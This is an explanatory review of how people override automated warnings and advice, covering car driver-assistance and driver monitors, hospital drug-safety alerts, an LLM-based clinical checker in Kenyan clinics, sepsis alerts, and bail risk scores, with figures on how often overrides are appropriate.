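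Other studies have found no clear benefit. Insurance claims for the same Nissans and BMWs did not fall further when partial automation was added to emergency braking and adaptive cruise control. A study of General Motors cars found no meaningful difference in freeway crash risk between those with and without Super Cruise, the company's partial automation system. Cicchino concludes that partial automation is a convenience feature unless strong evidence shows otherwise, but notes that the Nissan and BMW systems studied were early designs.

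Owners of 28% of the cars with Super Cruise never turned it on. Among the cars in which people did use it, nearly half had it on for less than 10% of the distance where it was available. With so little use, an effect on crashes while the system is engaged would be hard to detect in a comparison of all equipped cars.

Even a very good partial automation system could prevent only a small share of crashes. In 2021, rear-end crashes and unintentional lane departures on interstate highways made up 6% of police-reported crashes in the United States. If drivers used partial automation for half the miles they drove on those roads, it could prevent at most about 3% of all police-reported crashes, and emergency braking and lane keeping already prevent some of these.

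### Monitoring the driver

Partial automation depends on an attentive driver, so regulators increasingly require cars to check that the driver is paying attention. The early Nissan and BMW systems required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, but drivers can do that without looking at the road. Newer cars use cameras that track the driver's eyes. MdynamiX describes continuous driver monitoring as central to UN Regulation 171, which governs systems that share control with the driver. Monitoring matters more as carmakers introduce versions that let drivers take their hands off the wheel but still require them to watch the traffic.

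The European Union has also required a distraction warning in newly approved car models since 2024, and the requirement covers all newly registered cars from 2026. It applies whether or not the car has partial automation.

Drivers can override some of these monitors too. In the Which? survey, 32% said they had turned off the feature that detects drowsiness or inattention. In 2016, Reagan and colleagues found driver monitoring alerts switched on in 90% of the cars they checked. The figures are not comparable, because the survey asked whether drivers had ever switched the monitor off, while Reagan and colleagues recorded its setting at a single moment.

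Selection could be a bigger problem with distraction warnings than with lane keeping. A driver who often looks at a phone gets more warnings than an attentive one, and many of them are justified. The drivers who most need the monitor therefore have the most reason to silence it. No study appears to have tested whether they silence it more than other drivers do.

False alarms also give attentive drivers a reason to switch off the driver monitor. Smy reports that Mitsubishi updated the software of its Triton pickup in 2024 to make the monitor less sensitive. This may lead more drivers to leave it on, but it also lets more real inattention pass without a warning. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, has tried to discourage irritating designs by adding real-world driving to its tests from January 2026 and taking driver-friendliness into account.

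## Drug-safety alerts that clinicians override

Doctors override drug-safety alerts far more often than drivers switch off emergency braking. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research*, from July 2026, reports 850,672 medication alerts in one year and an override rate of 98%. Many alerts are false alarms; if every alert were worth obeying, override rates this high would remove most of the benefit. Researchers can often tell whether a particular override was right by checking the patient's chart.

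### How an alert works

When a clinician enters a prescription, the hospital's computer compares it with the patient's record, including other drugs, allergies, age and recent blood tests. If the prescription matches a rule, a warning appears, and the clinician must change the order or override the warning. In some systems, the clinician must also give a reason for overriding, such as "will monitor" or "patient has tolerated this drug in the past".

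*Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) describes a program that adjusts drug suggestions to a patient's kidney function at clinics affiliated with two Boston teaching hospitals. The kidneys clear many drugs from the blood, so when they work poorly, a normal dose can build up to a dangerous level. The program estimates kidney function from the patient's age, weight and a blood test. If the estimate is below 50 millilitres a minute, the program changes the suggested dose or frequency and offers substitutes for some drugs. Its rules cover about 356 drugs, which the hospitals chose from the medical literature with help from an expert panel.

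Most drug alerts come from fixed rules like these, not from models that learn from past prescriptions. Pharmacologists know many dangerous combinations and dose limits, so programmers can write them as rules. A doctor can then check the reason for a warning. A model would need many reliable examples of harm, and serious drug reactions are rare. Hospitals can also get the rules ready-made, since according to EHRIntelligence most alerts come from the companies that supply the record systems.

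A fixed rule can be correct about a drug in general but wrong for a particular patient. Wong and colleagues (2018) found several examples in a study of six intensive care units, which Poly and colleagues included in their review. When a doctor replaced one blood thinner with another, the program treated the old one as still active and warned about the combination. It also warned about paracetamol in patients who had reacted to a pill that combined paracetamol with another drug. Of 99 overridden paracetamol warnings, only ten concerned patients with a recorded allergy to paracetamol alone.

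### How often overrides are right

AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019) summarises a study by Nanji and colleagues (2018) of nearly 340,000 alert overrides at one hospital over three years. Clinicians there overrode 73% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts. Nanji and colleagues judged about 60% of the overrides appropriate and 40% inappropriate.

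Wong and colleagues found that intensive care clinicians overrode 88.5% of 24,231 alerts. Two pharmacists reviewed 2,448 of the overrides, using criteria such as whether the patient had taken the drug safely before, and judged 81.6% appropriate. They agreed with each other in 92% of cases. In both studies, the results varied greatly by type of alert.

| Type of alert | Overrides judged appropriate, all inpatients (Nanji and colleagues) | Overrides judged appropriate, intensive care (Wong and colleagues) |
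|---|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 98% | Not studied |
| Allergy | 96.5% | 83.4% |
| Drug interaction | 62% | 82% |
| Dose | No figure | 43.9% |
| Patient's age | 26.4% | 14.3% |
| Kidney function | 2.2% | 87.5% |

The kidney figures differ so much because the rules differed. An earlier study of intensive care at Wong's hospital found that only 27% of kidney overrides were appropriate. At the time, the hospital used alerts that its own staff had written and refined. It then bought a commercial system, and the number of alerts rose about fivefold. Unlike the old system, the new one warned about electrolytes such as potassium. These warnings made up half of the kidney overrides and were mostly unimportant. The share of appropriate overrides rose because the alerts had become worse, so the increase can't be used to judge whether doctors had become more careful.

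Among patients who went on to receive the drug, Wong and colleagues also found 16.5 injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. The difference remained after they adjusted for age, sex and how ill the patient was. However, 52 of the 56 injuries were only possibly due to the drug, and many were abnormal heart tracings that other researchers might not have counted as injuries.

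The rates also imply that roughly three quarters of the injuries followed appropriate overrides, because those were much more common. An appropriate override can still be unsafe, since a patient may need a risky drug and the alternative may have its own risks. For the same reason, the injury rate after inappropriate overrides overstates how many injuries clinicians would have prevented by obeying the alerts.

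Whether an override is appropriate can also depend on what the doctor does next. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of drug-interaction alerts in primary care, initially judged 338 of 496 overrides (68%) appropriate. Many of those doctors had said they would monitor the patient or take another precaution. The charts showed they did so in only 214 cases, or 43% of all the overrides. If the overrides were safe only with the precaution, the 68% figure is too high.

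### How much of the benefit overrides remove

L is the share of the possible benefit that overrides remove. If each true alert would prevent the same amount of harm and false alarms would prevent none, L equals the share of true alerts that clinicians override.

Chart reviewers usually examine only overridden alerts, so the number of accepted alerts that were true is unknown. The table therefore shows L under two assumptions. If every accepted alert was true, clinicians were good at telling true alerts from false ones, and L is as small as the data allow. If accepted alerts were true only as often as overridden ones, clinicians could not tell true alerts from false ones, and L equals the override rate. The outpatient figures come from an earlier study by Nanji and colleagues, and the intensive care figures come from Wong and colleagues.

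| Alert | Override rate | Overrides judged appropriate | L if every accepted alert was true | L if clinicians could not tell true from false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy, outpatients | 77.4% | 92% | 22% | 77% |
| Kidney function, outpatients | 78.0% | 12% | 76% | 78% |
| Kidney function, intensive care | 97.1% | 87.5% | 81% | 97% |

Outpatient clinicians overrode allergy and kidney alerts equally often. Most of the allergy alerts were probably false alarms. Of every 100 allergy alerts, clinicians overrode about 71 appropriately and six inappropriately, and accepted the other 23. If all 23 were true, overrides removed 6/(6 + 23), or roughly a fifth, of the alerts' benefit. Clinicians inappropriately overrode about 69 of every 100 kidney alerts, which removed at least three quarters of the benefit, even if every accepted alert was true.

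A high share of appropriate overrides is not reassuring by itself. In the intensive care figures, reviewers judged seven in eight overrides of kidney alerts appropriate, but clinicians accepted so few that the other eighth of overrides included most of the true alerts. This row is less certain than the others because Wong and colleagues reviewed only selected kinds of alert within each type, while the override rate covers all of them.

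Real losses could be larger than the lower estimates, because some accepted alerts have no lasting effect. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* found that many physicians appeared to accept an alert but then reissued the same prescription. The researchers counted this as an override if it happened within 48 hours.

### Which clinicians override most

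These estimates pool all clinicians, so they cannot show whether some lose far more of the benefit than others. Cho, Slight and colleagues compared 422 primary care physicians in the Boston network in *The Effect of Provider Characteristics on the Responses to Medication-Related Decision Support* (2015). They report that trainees, physicians with fewer daily patients, and graduates of the five top-ranked medical schools overrode alerts more often.

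But this finding depends on the measure. Cho and colleagues adjusted the override rate for how many prescriptions each physician wrote, which seems to produce high rates for physicians who prescribe little. The unadjusted share of alerts that physicians overrode hardly differed between the groups.

| Physicians | Share of alerts overridden | Rate adjusted for number of prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
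| Trainees | 45% | 0.70 |
| Staff physicians | 49% | 0.39 |
| Up to 4 patients a day | 46% | 0.77 |
| More than 12 patients a day | 47% | 0.18 |
| Top five medical schools | 47% | 0.60 |
| Other medical schools | 48% | 0.42 |

The share of alerts overridden is the better guide to how physicians respond once they see an alert. Trainees overrode a slightly smaller share than staff physicians. The clearest difference was by age. Physicians in the oldest group, aged about 59 and over, overrode 57% of alerts, compared with 45% to 50% in the younger groups.

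*Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* reports the opposite effect of seniority in an emergency department. Trainees there overrode 64% of alerts and senior faculty 56%, so neither study supports a general rule about experience.

Individual clinicians differ much more than these groups do. Researchers who logged 157,482 responses from 1,717 outpatient prescribers found an average override rate of 45%, but estimated that individual rates ranged from about 14% to 77%. Differences between prescribers explained 11% of the variation in responses overall, and about a quarter for age and kidney alerts, where overrides are most often wrong. Of the 92 prescribers who received at least ten kidney alerts, 36 overrode at least 90% of them, including nine who overrode all of them.

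### Why high overriders may not be worse doctors

A doctor may override more alerts because of the patients they see. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (October 2025) examined 2,361 alerts about anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients who are genetically slow to break these drugs down. Clinicians in family and internal medicine overrode 52% of the alerts, while those in emergency care overrode 4%.

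Differences between patients could explain much of this large gap between specialties. Clinicians overrode 60% of alerts when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, but only about 4% when the patient had not, and family doctors probably see more patients who already use these drugs. Doctors also often override an alert because the patient has tolerated the drug before. This is one of the most common reasons they give, and reviewers often accept it.

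Cho and colleagues' 2014 study of kidney alerts comes closest to testing whether high overriders make worse decisions. Among prescribers who had received more than 20 kidney alerts, they compared the 25 who overrode most with ten of the others. Reviewers who did not know any individual's override rate judged 28.4% of the high overriders' overrides appropriate, almost the same as the 31.6% for the others.

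Among physicians alone the gap was wider, at 29.3% against 40.4%, but it could easily be due to chance. For the diabetes drug metformin, 21% of overrides by the high overriders were appropriate, compared with 54% of those by other physicians. That difference was statistically significant, but it was one of many comparisons, and it was reversed among nurse practitioners.

The high overriders overrode 95% of their alerts and the others 79%. Even if each override was about as likely to be right in both groups, the high overriders made more inappropriate overrides, about 68 per 100 alerts compared with 54. If every accepted alert was true, about three quarters of the alerts were true in both groups, and overrides removed 93% of the benefit among the high overriders and 72% among the others. The high overriders may therefore have lost more of the benefit without being any worse at choosing which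 alerts to override.

The whole network also showed some selection. The 40 prescribers with the most kidney alerts, who presumably prescribed most often for patients with weak kidneys, overrode 90.5% of those alerts, while the other 544 overrode 70%. The average override rate is therefore about 71% if each prescriber counts once, but 78% if each alert counts once.

A better study would have reviewers judge a random sample of each prescriber's accepted alerts as well as their overrides. It would compare alerts of the same type in similar patients and record the patients' outcomes. Researchers could also hide some of the less serious alerts at random. They could then compare harm in patients whose doctors saw the alert with harm in those whose doctors did not, separately for high and low overriders, to measure how much the alerts help each group's patients.

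The effect of overrides on safety can also depend on which patients' alerts doctors override. In the emergency department study, clinicians overrode 57% of alerts for the sickest patients and 69% for the least sick. In the painkiller study, clinicians overrode 30% of alerts for patients who break the drugs down most slowly and 39% for those with a milder problem. If higher-risk patients had more to gain from the alerts, overrides removed less of the safety benefit than the overall override rate suggests.

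### Alert fatigue

Another possible explanation for inappropriate overrides is *alert fatigue*, in which clinicians respond less to warnings because they receive too many. A careful doctor who sees mostly false alarms may dismiss a true one by habit, but might respond well to the same warning in a system with fewer alerts.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations for alert fatigue, using records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The *overload* explanation is that clinicians have too much information to separate useful alerts from useless ones. The *desensitisation* explanation is that they respond less to an alert the more often they see it. Reducing the number of useless alerts would address overload, while retiring old alerts or changing how they look would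 address desensitisation.

The results were clearest for reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept a reminder for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients they saw made no difference. Ancker and colleagues interpret these results to mean that complex work and uninformative alerts overloaded clinicians, not the amount of work.

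About a third of the drug alerts were repeats, and when clinicians had overridden the first one, they overrode later ones 99.9% of the time. Some of this may be fatigue, but some may be sensible, since a doctor who has already decided that a warning does not apply to a patient has little reason to reconsider when it reappears. The study also compared different clinicians, and those who received more reminders may have had patients for whom the reminders were less suitable.

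Evidence for overload was weaker for drug alerts, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them and the acceptance rate could hardly fall further. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% and physicians 0.2%.

Ancker and colleagues found no sign of desensitisation, but they could test for it on only six new reminders, none of which was a drug alert. Acceptance of one, for flu vaccination, peaked early and then fell, probably because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. The clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have stopped paying attention to reminders in general before the new ones appeared. In an earlier study that they cite, however, doctors' response rate to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

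Clinicians overrode 40% of the painkiller alerts in 2020, 34% in 2022 and 40% in 2024. These rates do not suggest that clinicians steadily paid less attention, though new staff may have replaced some of those who had grown tired of the alerts.

Clinicians with alert fatigue still follow some alerts. Wong and colleagues found that clinicians in intensive care units overrode 97% of kidney alerts but only 2% of alerts about drugs that are unsafe for older people. The researchers suggest that the age alerts fitted individual patients better. Reviewers judged 18 of the 21 overrides of age alerts inappropriate.

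The design of an alert therefore seems to matter at least as much as the person who reads it. Removing irrelevant alerts may help, but the effect was modest in the one before-and-after study that Ancker and colleagues cite. Pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before a hospital removed the irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards.

### Filtering alerts with machine learning

Recent projects use machine learning to decide which warnings a doctor should see. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025) tested MedGuard, a system that looks for prescriptions that don't match the patient's recorded diagnoses. It raised alerts on 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions, and doctors accepted 57% of them. The paper compares it with another system, MedAware, which raised alerts at a rate of 0.4% on a hospital ward, 43% of which were accepted.

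These acceptance rates are far higher than those for most rule-based alerts, but they do not measure safety. A doctor could accept a MedGuard alert by adding a missing diagnosis to the record, which may leave the patient's treatment unchanged. The study also had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the alerts reduced harm to patients.

A filter can also remove true warnings. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, a set of case studies from January 2026, describes MedAware at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. MedAware produced nearly 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rules. Its alerts were five times more clinically relevant and led to more than eight times as many prescription changes.

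If "five times more relevant" refers to the share of alerts that were relevant, then MedAware gave doctors only about a twentieth as many relevant alerts as the old rules did. Similarly, the eightfold increase in prescription changes would be a great improvement if it refers to the total, but if it refers to changes per alert, there were fewer than a tenth as many changes overall. For the patient, a true alert that the filter hides is no better than one that the doctor overrides. Hidden alerts also aren't counted as overrides, so the override rate could fall while the loss of benefit grows.

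However, learned systems can find errors that the rules miss. The same case studies describe a test at two medical centres in Boston, where the existing system would not have produced 68% of MedAware's 10,668 alerts. Reviewers checked a sample of the alerts against patients' charts and found that about 80% were clinically valid. This suggests using such a system alongside the most reliable rules, at least until researchers know which true alerts it misses.

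Allergy alerts are safer to filter first because most overrides of them are appropriate. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (January 2026) uses records of drugs that patients have tolerated to find warnings that are probably false. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling*, a review from September 2026, describes a similar prototype, HELIOT, which also reads free-text descriptions of past reactions. HELIOT was more accurate than conventional rules, but its developers tested it only on synthetic patients.

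Hospitals can make an alert less intrusive instead of removing it, but doctors may then ignore it. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (August 2026) reports that alerts at the "warning" level stopped 54% of the prescriptions they flagged, while those at the lower "reminder" level stopped 1%. The two levels covered different kinds of error, so the gap is not entirely due to presentation. Even so, moving a useful alert to the lower level would probably eliminate nearly all of its effect.

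Overrides could help train a filter. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes treating overrides as information about what clinicians prefer, and notes that earlier models of override behaviour aimed to suppress or audit them. This could work well for duplicate-drug alerts, where nearly all overrides are appropriate. But for the outpatient kidney alerts, a model that learned to hide whatever doctors usually dismiss would remove warnings that were mostly correct. Developers would also need reviewers' judgements or patient outcomes to teach a model which overrides were appropriate.

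## AI that checks clinicians' decisions

Most drug alerts compare a prescription with fixed rules. A language model can check much more of a consultation, including the notes on symptoms, the choice of tests and the diagnosis. Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested such a checker on a large scale. Most of its patients see clinical officers rather than doctors. Clinical officers have three years of training and a one-year internship.

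### How AI Consult works

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the checker, AI Consult, which runs in the background of Penda's electronic records. Whenever a clinician finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o model, with a summary of the relevant treatment guidelines. The clinician then sees one of three signals:

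- A green tick means that the model found no problem.
- A yellow bell means a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- A red pop-up means a safety-critical problem, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing.

The clinician can acknowledge a red warning without changing anything. If they change the notes, the model rechecks them. Penda counts a visit as "left in red" if the last signal for any part of it was red.

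An earlier version gave clinicians advice only if they clicked a button. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* reports that use of that version rose from 4% to 47% of consultations over eight months in 2024. The paper warns that overconfident clinicians will underuse a tool they must deliberately consult, but this warning is based on usage records and staff interviews rather than a comparison of clinicians' confidence with their accuracy.

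### Effect on errors

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. The study covers 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it, who saw almost 40,000 patients in total. For clinicians without the tool, the checker still ran but only recorded the signals it would have shown.

A panel of 108 physicians then rated a random sample of 5,666 visits from the written records, without knowing that the study involved an AI tool. The first month was a trial run, and the main results cover the seven weeks from 1 March.

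| Kind of error | Reduction with AI Consult, first month | Reduction, main period | Error rate when the last signal was red | Error rate when it was green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 16.7% | 31.8% | 33.3% | 14.5% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% | 29.4% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% | 46.2% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% | 68.1% | 33.6% |

In the main period, the tool prevented about one treatment error for every 14 visits. In the first month, the reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance.

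The last two columns combine both groups of clinicians and show how well the signals matched the physicians' judgement. Red signals about treatment were informative, but the physicians found no treatment error in about a third of the visits that ended with such a signal, so some of those overrides were probably appropriate. Red signals about tests did not predict errors, so clinicians may have lost little by ignoring them.

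These results may overstate the improvement in care, because the physicians could judge only what clinicians had written down. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, and the largest improvement was in history-taking, where a question that was asked but not recorded can look as if it was never asked. The physicians also agreed only moderately with each other about which visits contained errors. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

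### Red warnings that clinicians left unresolved

At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended in red in both groups, so the warnings were having little effect. Penda reviewed the warnings, found them mostly sound, and began what it calls active deployment. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others, while managers told clinicians how their left-in-red rates compared with their peers' and praised those who did well. The rate then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. Penda had also made the tool faster and more reliable, so active deployment may not explain the whole drop.

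These figures give a rough estimate of L, the share of the full-use gain that overrides remove. If clinicians had resolved every red warning, no visits would have ended in red. They reduced the share of visits ending in red from 40% to 20%, half of the possible reduction, so L was about 50%. In the first weeks, L was close to 100%. The estimate treats all red warnings as correct and equally important. It also relies on the checker's own rating, which a clinician could improve by rewriting the notes without changing the treatment.

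Clinicians may never have seen some of the unresolved warnings, so not all of them can be counted as overrides. During the first month, an infant with a fever and low oxygen died after the checker produced several red warnings. The pop-ups did not yet appear reliably, and Korom and colleagues could not tell whether the clinician had seen them.

Clinicians with the tool also began to avoid mistakes before any warning appeared. The share of their visits in which a first signal was red fell from 45% to 35%, while in the other group it stayed at 45% to 50%. A count of overrides would not include this part of the benefit.

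Responses varied widely among clinicians. The 10% with the lowest rates left up to 20% of their visits in red at the start and none by the end. Most others improved too, but rates among the highest 10% rose again towards the end of the study. Korom and colleagues suggest that these clinicians may have been generally disengaged.

They might also have been less accurate, but the left-in-red rate cannot show whether they were. If one clinician makes a serious mistake in 20% of visits and another in 60%, and each ignores half of the resulting warnings, the first leaves 10% of visits in red and the second 30%, even though they are equally willing to take advice. Korom and colleagues do not compare clinicians' responses to warnings with their accuracy without the tool in their main analysis.

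### The randomised trial of patient outcomes

Fewer recorded errors do not guarantee healthier patients. In the 2025 rollout, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult said in a follow-up call that they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of patients whose clinicians did not have it. This difference could easily be due to chance.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues later ran a more rigorous test of outcomes at Penda's clinics, from April to July 2025, and published it in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, then checked whether treatment had failed within 14 days. Failures included patients returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

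Treatment failed for 2.2% of 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of 4,654 in the other group. The groups were spread unevenly across clinics, and after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. Agweyu and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could have missed a smaller improvement. A separate review of 2,000 records again found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group.

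The earlier rollout may have made a benefit harder to detect. It ended four days before the trial began, so many clinicians in the trial's comparison group had probably just spent eleven weeks using AI Consult and learning from it.

Overrides could also have reduced the benefit. Unlike in the rollout, clinicians had no extra incentives to follow the advice. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red warnings and judged 92% safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. If all the warnings were equally valuable, overrides removed between 23% of their benefit (if partial compliance was as good as full compliance) and 81% (if partial compliance achieved nothing).

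The reviewers considered 716 of the 1,000 decisions unjustified. Clinicians rejected the advice outright only 232 times and followed it in part 573 times. At least 289 of the cases of partial compliance must have been unjustified, even if every outright rejection and every full acceptance was too. If the full acceptances were justified, the number rises to at least 484. Counting only outright rejections would therefore miss most of the unjustified decisions.

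### Why prompt responses to sepsis alerts mislead

Comparing patients whose clinicians heeded a warning with patients whose clinicians did not can greatly exaggerate the harm of ignoring it. A well-known example involves the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine-learning program from Johns Hopkins University. It monitors hospital records for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Clinicians can open its alerts and record whether they think the patient has sepsis.

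A 2022 study at five American hospitals compared sepsis patients whose TREWS alert a clinician had confirmed within three hours with other sepsis patients TREWS had flagged. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* reports that patients were 18% less likely to die in hospital when clinicians acted on the alerts.

But the two groups of patients were different to begin with. Clinicians at these hospitals were more likely to dismiss an alert for a sepsis patient who lacked the usual symptoms or was severely ill in other ways. Both make sepsis harder to recognise, and severely ill patients are more likely to die however quickly someone reads the alert. Clinicians were also more likely to dismiss alerts for younger patients, who survive more often, so not every difference exaggerates the benefit.

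The clinicians and their working conditions differed too. Emergency department staff and recent TREWS users responded faster, and clinicians dismissed more alerts in the evening and at night. Emergency departments have set routines for treating sepsis, so their patients might have received antibiotics quickly even without TREWS. A clinician who confirms an alert has also concluded that the patient has sepsis, and may have done so before seeing the alert.

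Modest differences could create a gap this size. Suppose the alert has no effect, and clinicians confirm it for patients with clear symptoms but not for those with confusing symptoms. If 10% of the first group and 12% of the second die, patients with a confirmed alert would be 17% less likely to die. Statistical adjustment can correct for differences that the hospital recorded, but probably not for how attentive a clinician was or how obvious the case looked at the bedside. The Coronary Drug Project had the same problem, since men who took their placebo faithfully died less often than those who didn't.

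Later reports have not always made this distinction. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared TREWS in May 2026 because it found the device substantially equivalent to one already on the market. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, an article from October 2026, calls the TREWS research a trial that "showed reduced sepsis mortality", although the researchers did not randomly assign patients or clinicians.

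Studies of other sepsis alerts give better evidence on whether such systems help. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a randomised trial in Thailand in which the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%. In another trial, at a single hospital, an alert combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the typical wait for antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours.

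The evidence on deaths is less consistent. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* cites one randomised study that found lower mortality and another that found no material effect on sepsis outcomes. *Digital innovation in healthcare* examined records of 718,000 patients at English hospital groups. After three of the groups introduced sepsis screening, mortality fell in each, but the fall was significant in only two once the researchers allowed for existing trends. These studies count all patients, including those whose alerts clinicians ignored, so they estimate the benefit achieved in practice rather than how much benefit is lost when an alert is ignored.

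### Rejecting good advice and rejecting bad advice

Penda's clinicians often ignored good advice from the earlier, on-request version of AI Consult, and they did not reliably reject its harmful advice. Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 consultations from 2024. The model's patient-management guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of the consultations, but clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62%. The model made an actively harmful recommendation in 115 consultations, and 67 of these appeared in the final notes.

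Experienced specialists did better in an experiment in late 2025. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, asked 228 American critical care physicians to choose treatments for up to six difficult sepsis cases. The treatments combined different amounts of fluid and doses of drugs that raise blood pressure. One randomly chosen case came without advice. For the others, each physician saw one of three kinds of advice from an AI model. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

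| What the physicians saw | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the model. They also did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid, but their nine-point advantage over physicians without advice could be due to chance.

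The physicians succeeded by adjusting the advice rather than by spotting and rejecting bad recommendations. When a recommendation was poor, they often chose a treatment one step away from it, such as the next higher amount of fluid, and these choices were much more likely to be optimal than treatments further away. They chose the exact treatment the model recommended in 27% of cases, compared with 8% for physicians who had not seen the recommendation, and this increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor. A few physicians said the recommendation had made them think harder about the patient.

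By a strict count, these physicians overrode the recommendation 73% of the time, and they made much better decisions than they would have by always following it. But the cases were difficult, and the model is weaker on difficult cases. Sivaraman and colleagues estimated from the records of 6,928 sepsis patients that following the model would have led to better outcomes overall than the clinicians' actual decisions. Overriding the model as readily in routine cases could therefore do harm.

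### Advice that is sometimes withheld

If people reject good advice partly because they get too much of it, advising less often might make them more likely to accept an AI system's advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this with members of the public who made personal finance decisions. Some received advice on every decision. Others were told that the AI would advise selectively, and it withheld advice on a random subset of decisions. The advice was always appropriate, and participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

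Withholding some of the advice led people who considered themselves financially expert to accept more of the rest, while those who did not consider themselves expert tended to accept less. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to mental effort. People who trust their own judgement have to weigh it against each recommendation, so fewer recommendations mean less work, whereas people who feel unsure rely on the advice and have to solve the problem alone without it.

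When the AI advised on every decision, the self-rated experts accepted less of its advice as the experiment went on, a decline that resembles alert fatigue among clinicians. Withholding some of the advice reduced this decline, and there was tentative evidence that it also made their decisions more accurate. Accepting more advice was an improvement here because the advice was always sound. If the AI were less reliable, withholding some advice could also lead people to accept more bad advice.

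Because self-rated expertise can differ from skill, this group could include both people who judge well without help and overconfident people who badly need advice. Only the overconfident people would produce the harmful form of selective override.

### Whether less accurate clinicians override more

None of these studies shows that less accurate clinicians override AI advice more often. Sivaraman and colleagues gave each physician at most one case without advice, too few to judge any individual's accuracy. In the trial at Penda, Agweyu and colleagues report how often clinicians followed red warnings overall, but not whether less accurate clinicians followed fewer. The closest evidence comes from the two experiments by Caplin and Martin, in which people who misjudged their own accuracy gained less from AI, but neither experiment counted overrides.

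Penda could test this directly because its checker can run silently. Physicians would first rate the decisions each clinician made while the signals were hidden. Penda would then turn the signals on, and reviewers would judge which red warnings were correct and measure what share of those each clinician left unresolved.

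## Judges who overrule bail algorithms

The clinical studies could not establish whether people who override more often also make worse overrides. Bail courts offer better evidence, because many judges handle similar cases and the courts record what defendants do after release. Researchers can therefore estimate how good each judge's overrides are.

### Risk scores and recommendations

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The judge can also attach conditions to release, such as supervision or a cash payment. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) reports that bail hearings last two to five minutes and that most courts now use risk assessment tools.

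A *pretrial risk score* estimates how likely a defendant is to commit *misconduct*, which means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that most pretrial risk algorithms use older statistical methods rather than machine learning. A typical one assigns points for factors such as age, past convictions and pending charges, then adds them up. The review cites an assessment of six pretrial algorithms, in which a random defendant who went on to commit misconduct had a higher score than a random defendant who did not in 64% to 73% of comparisons, against the 50% expected by chance.

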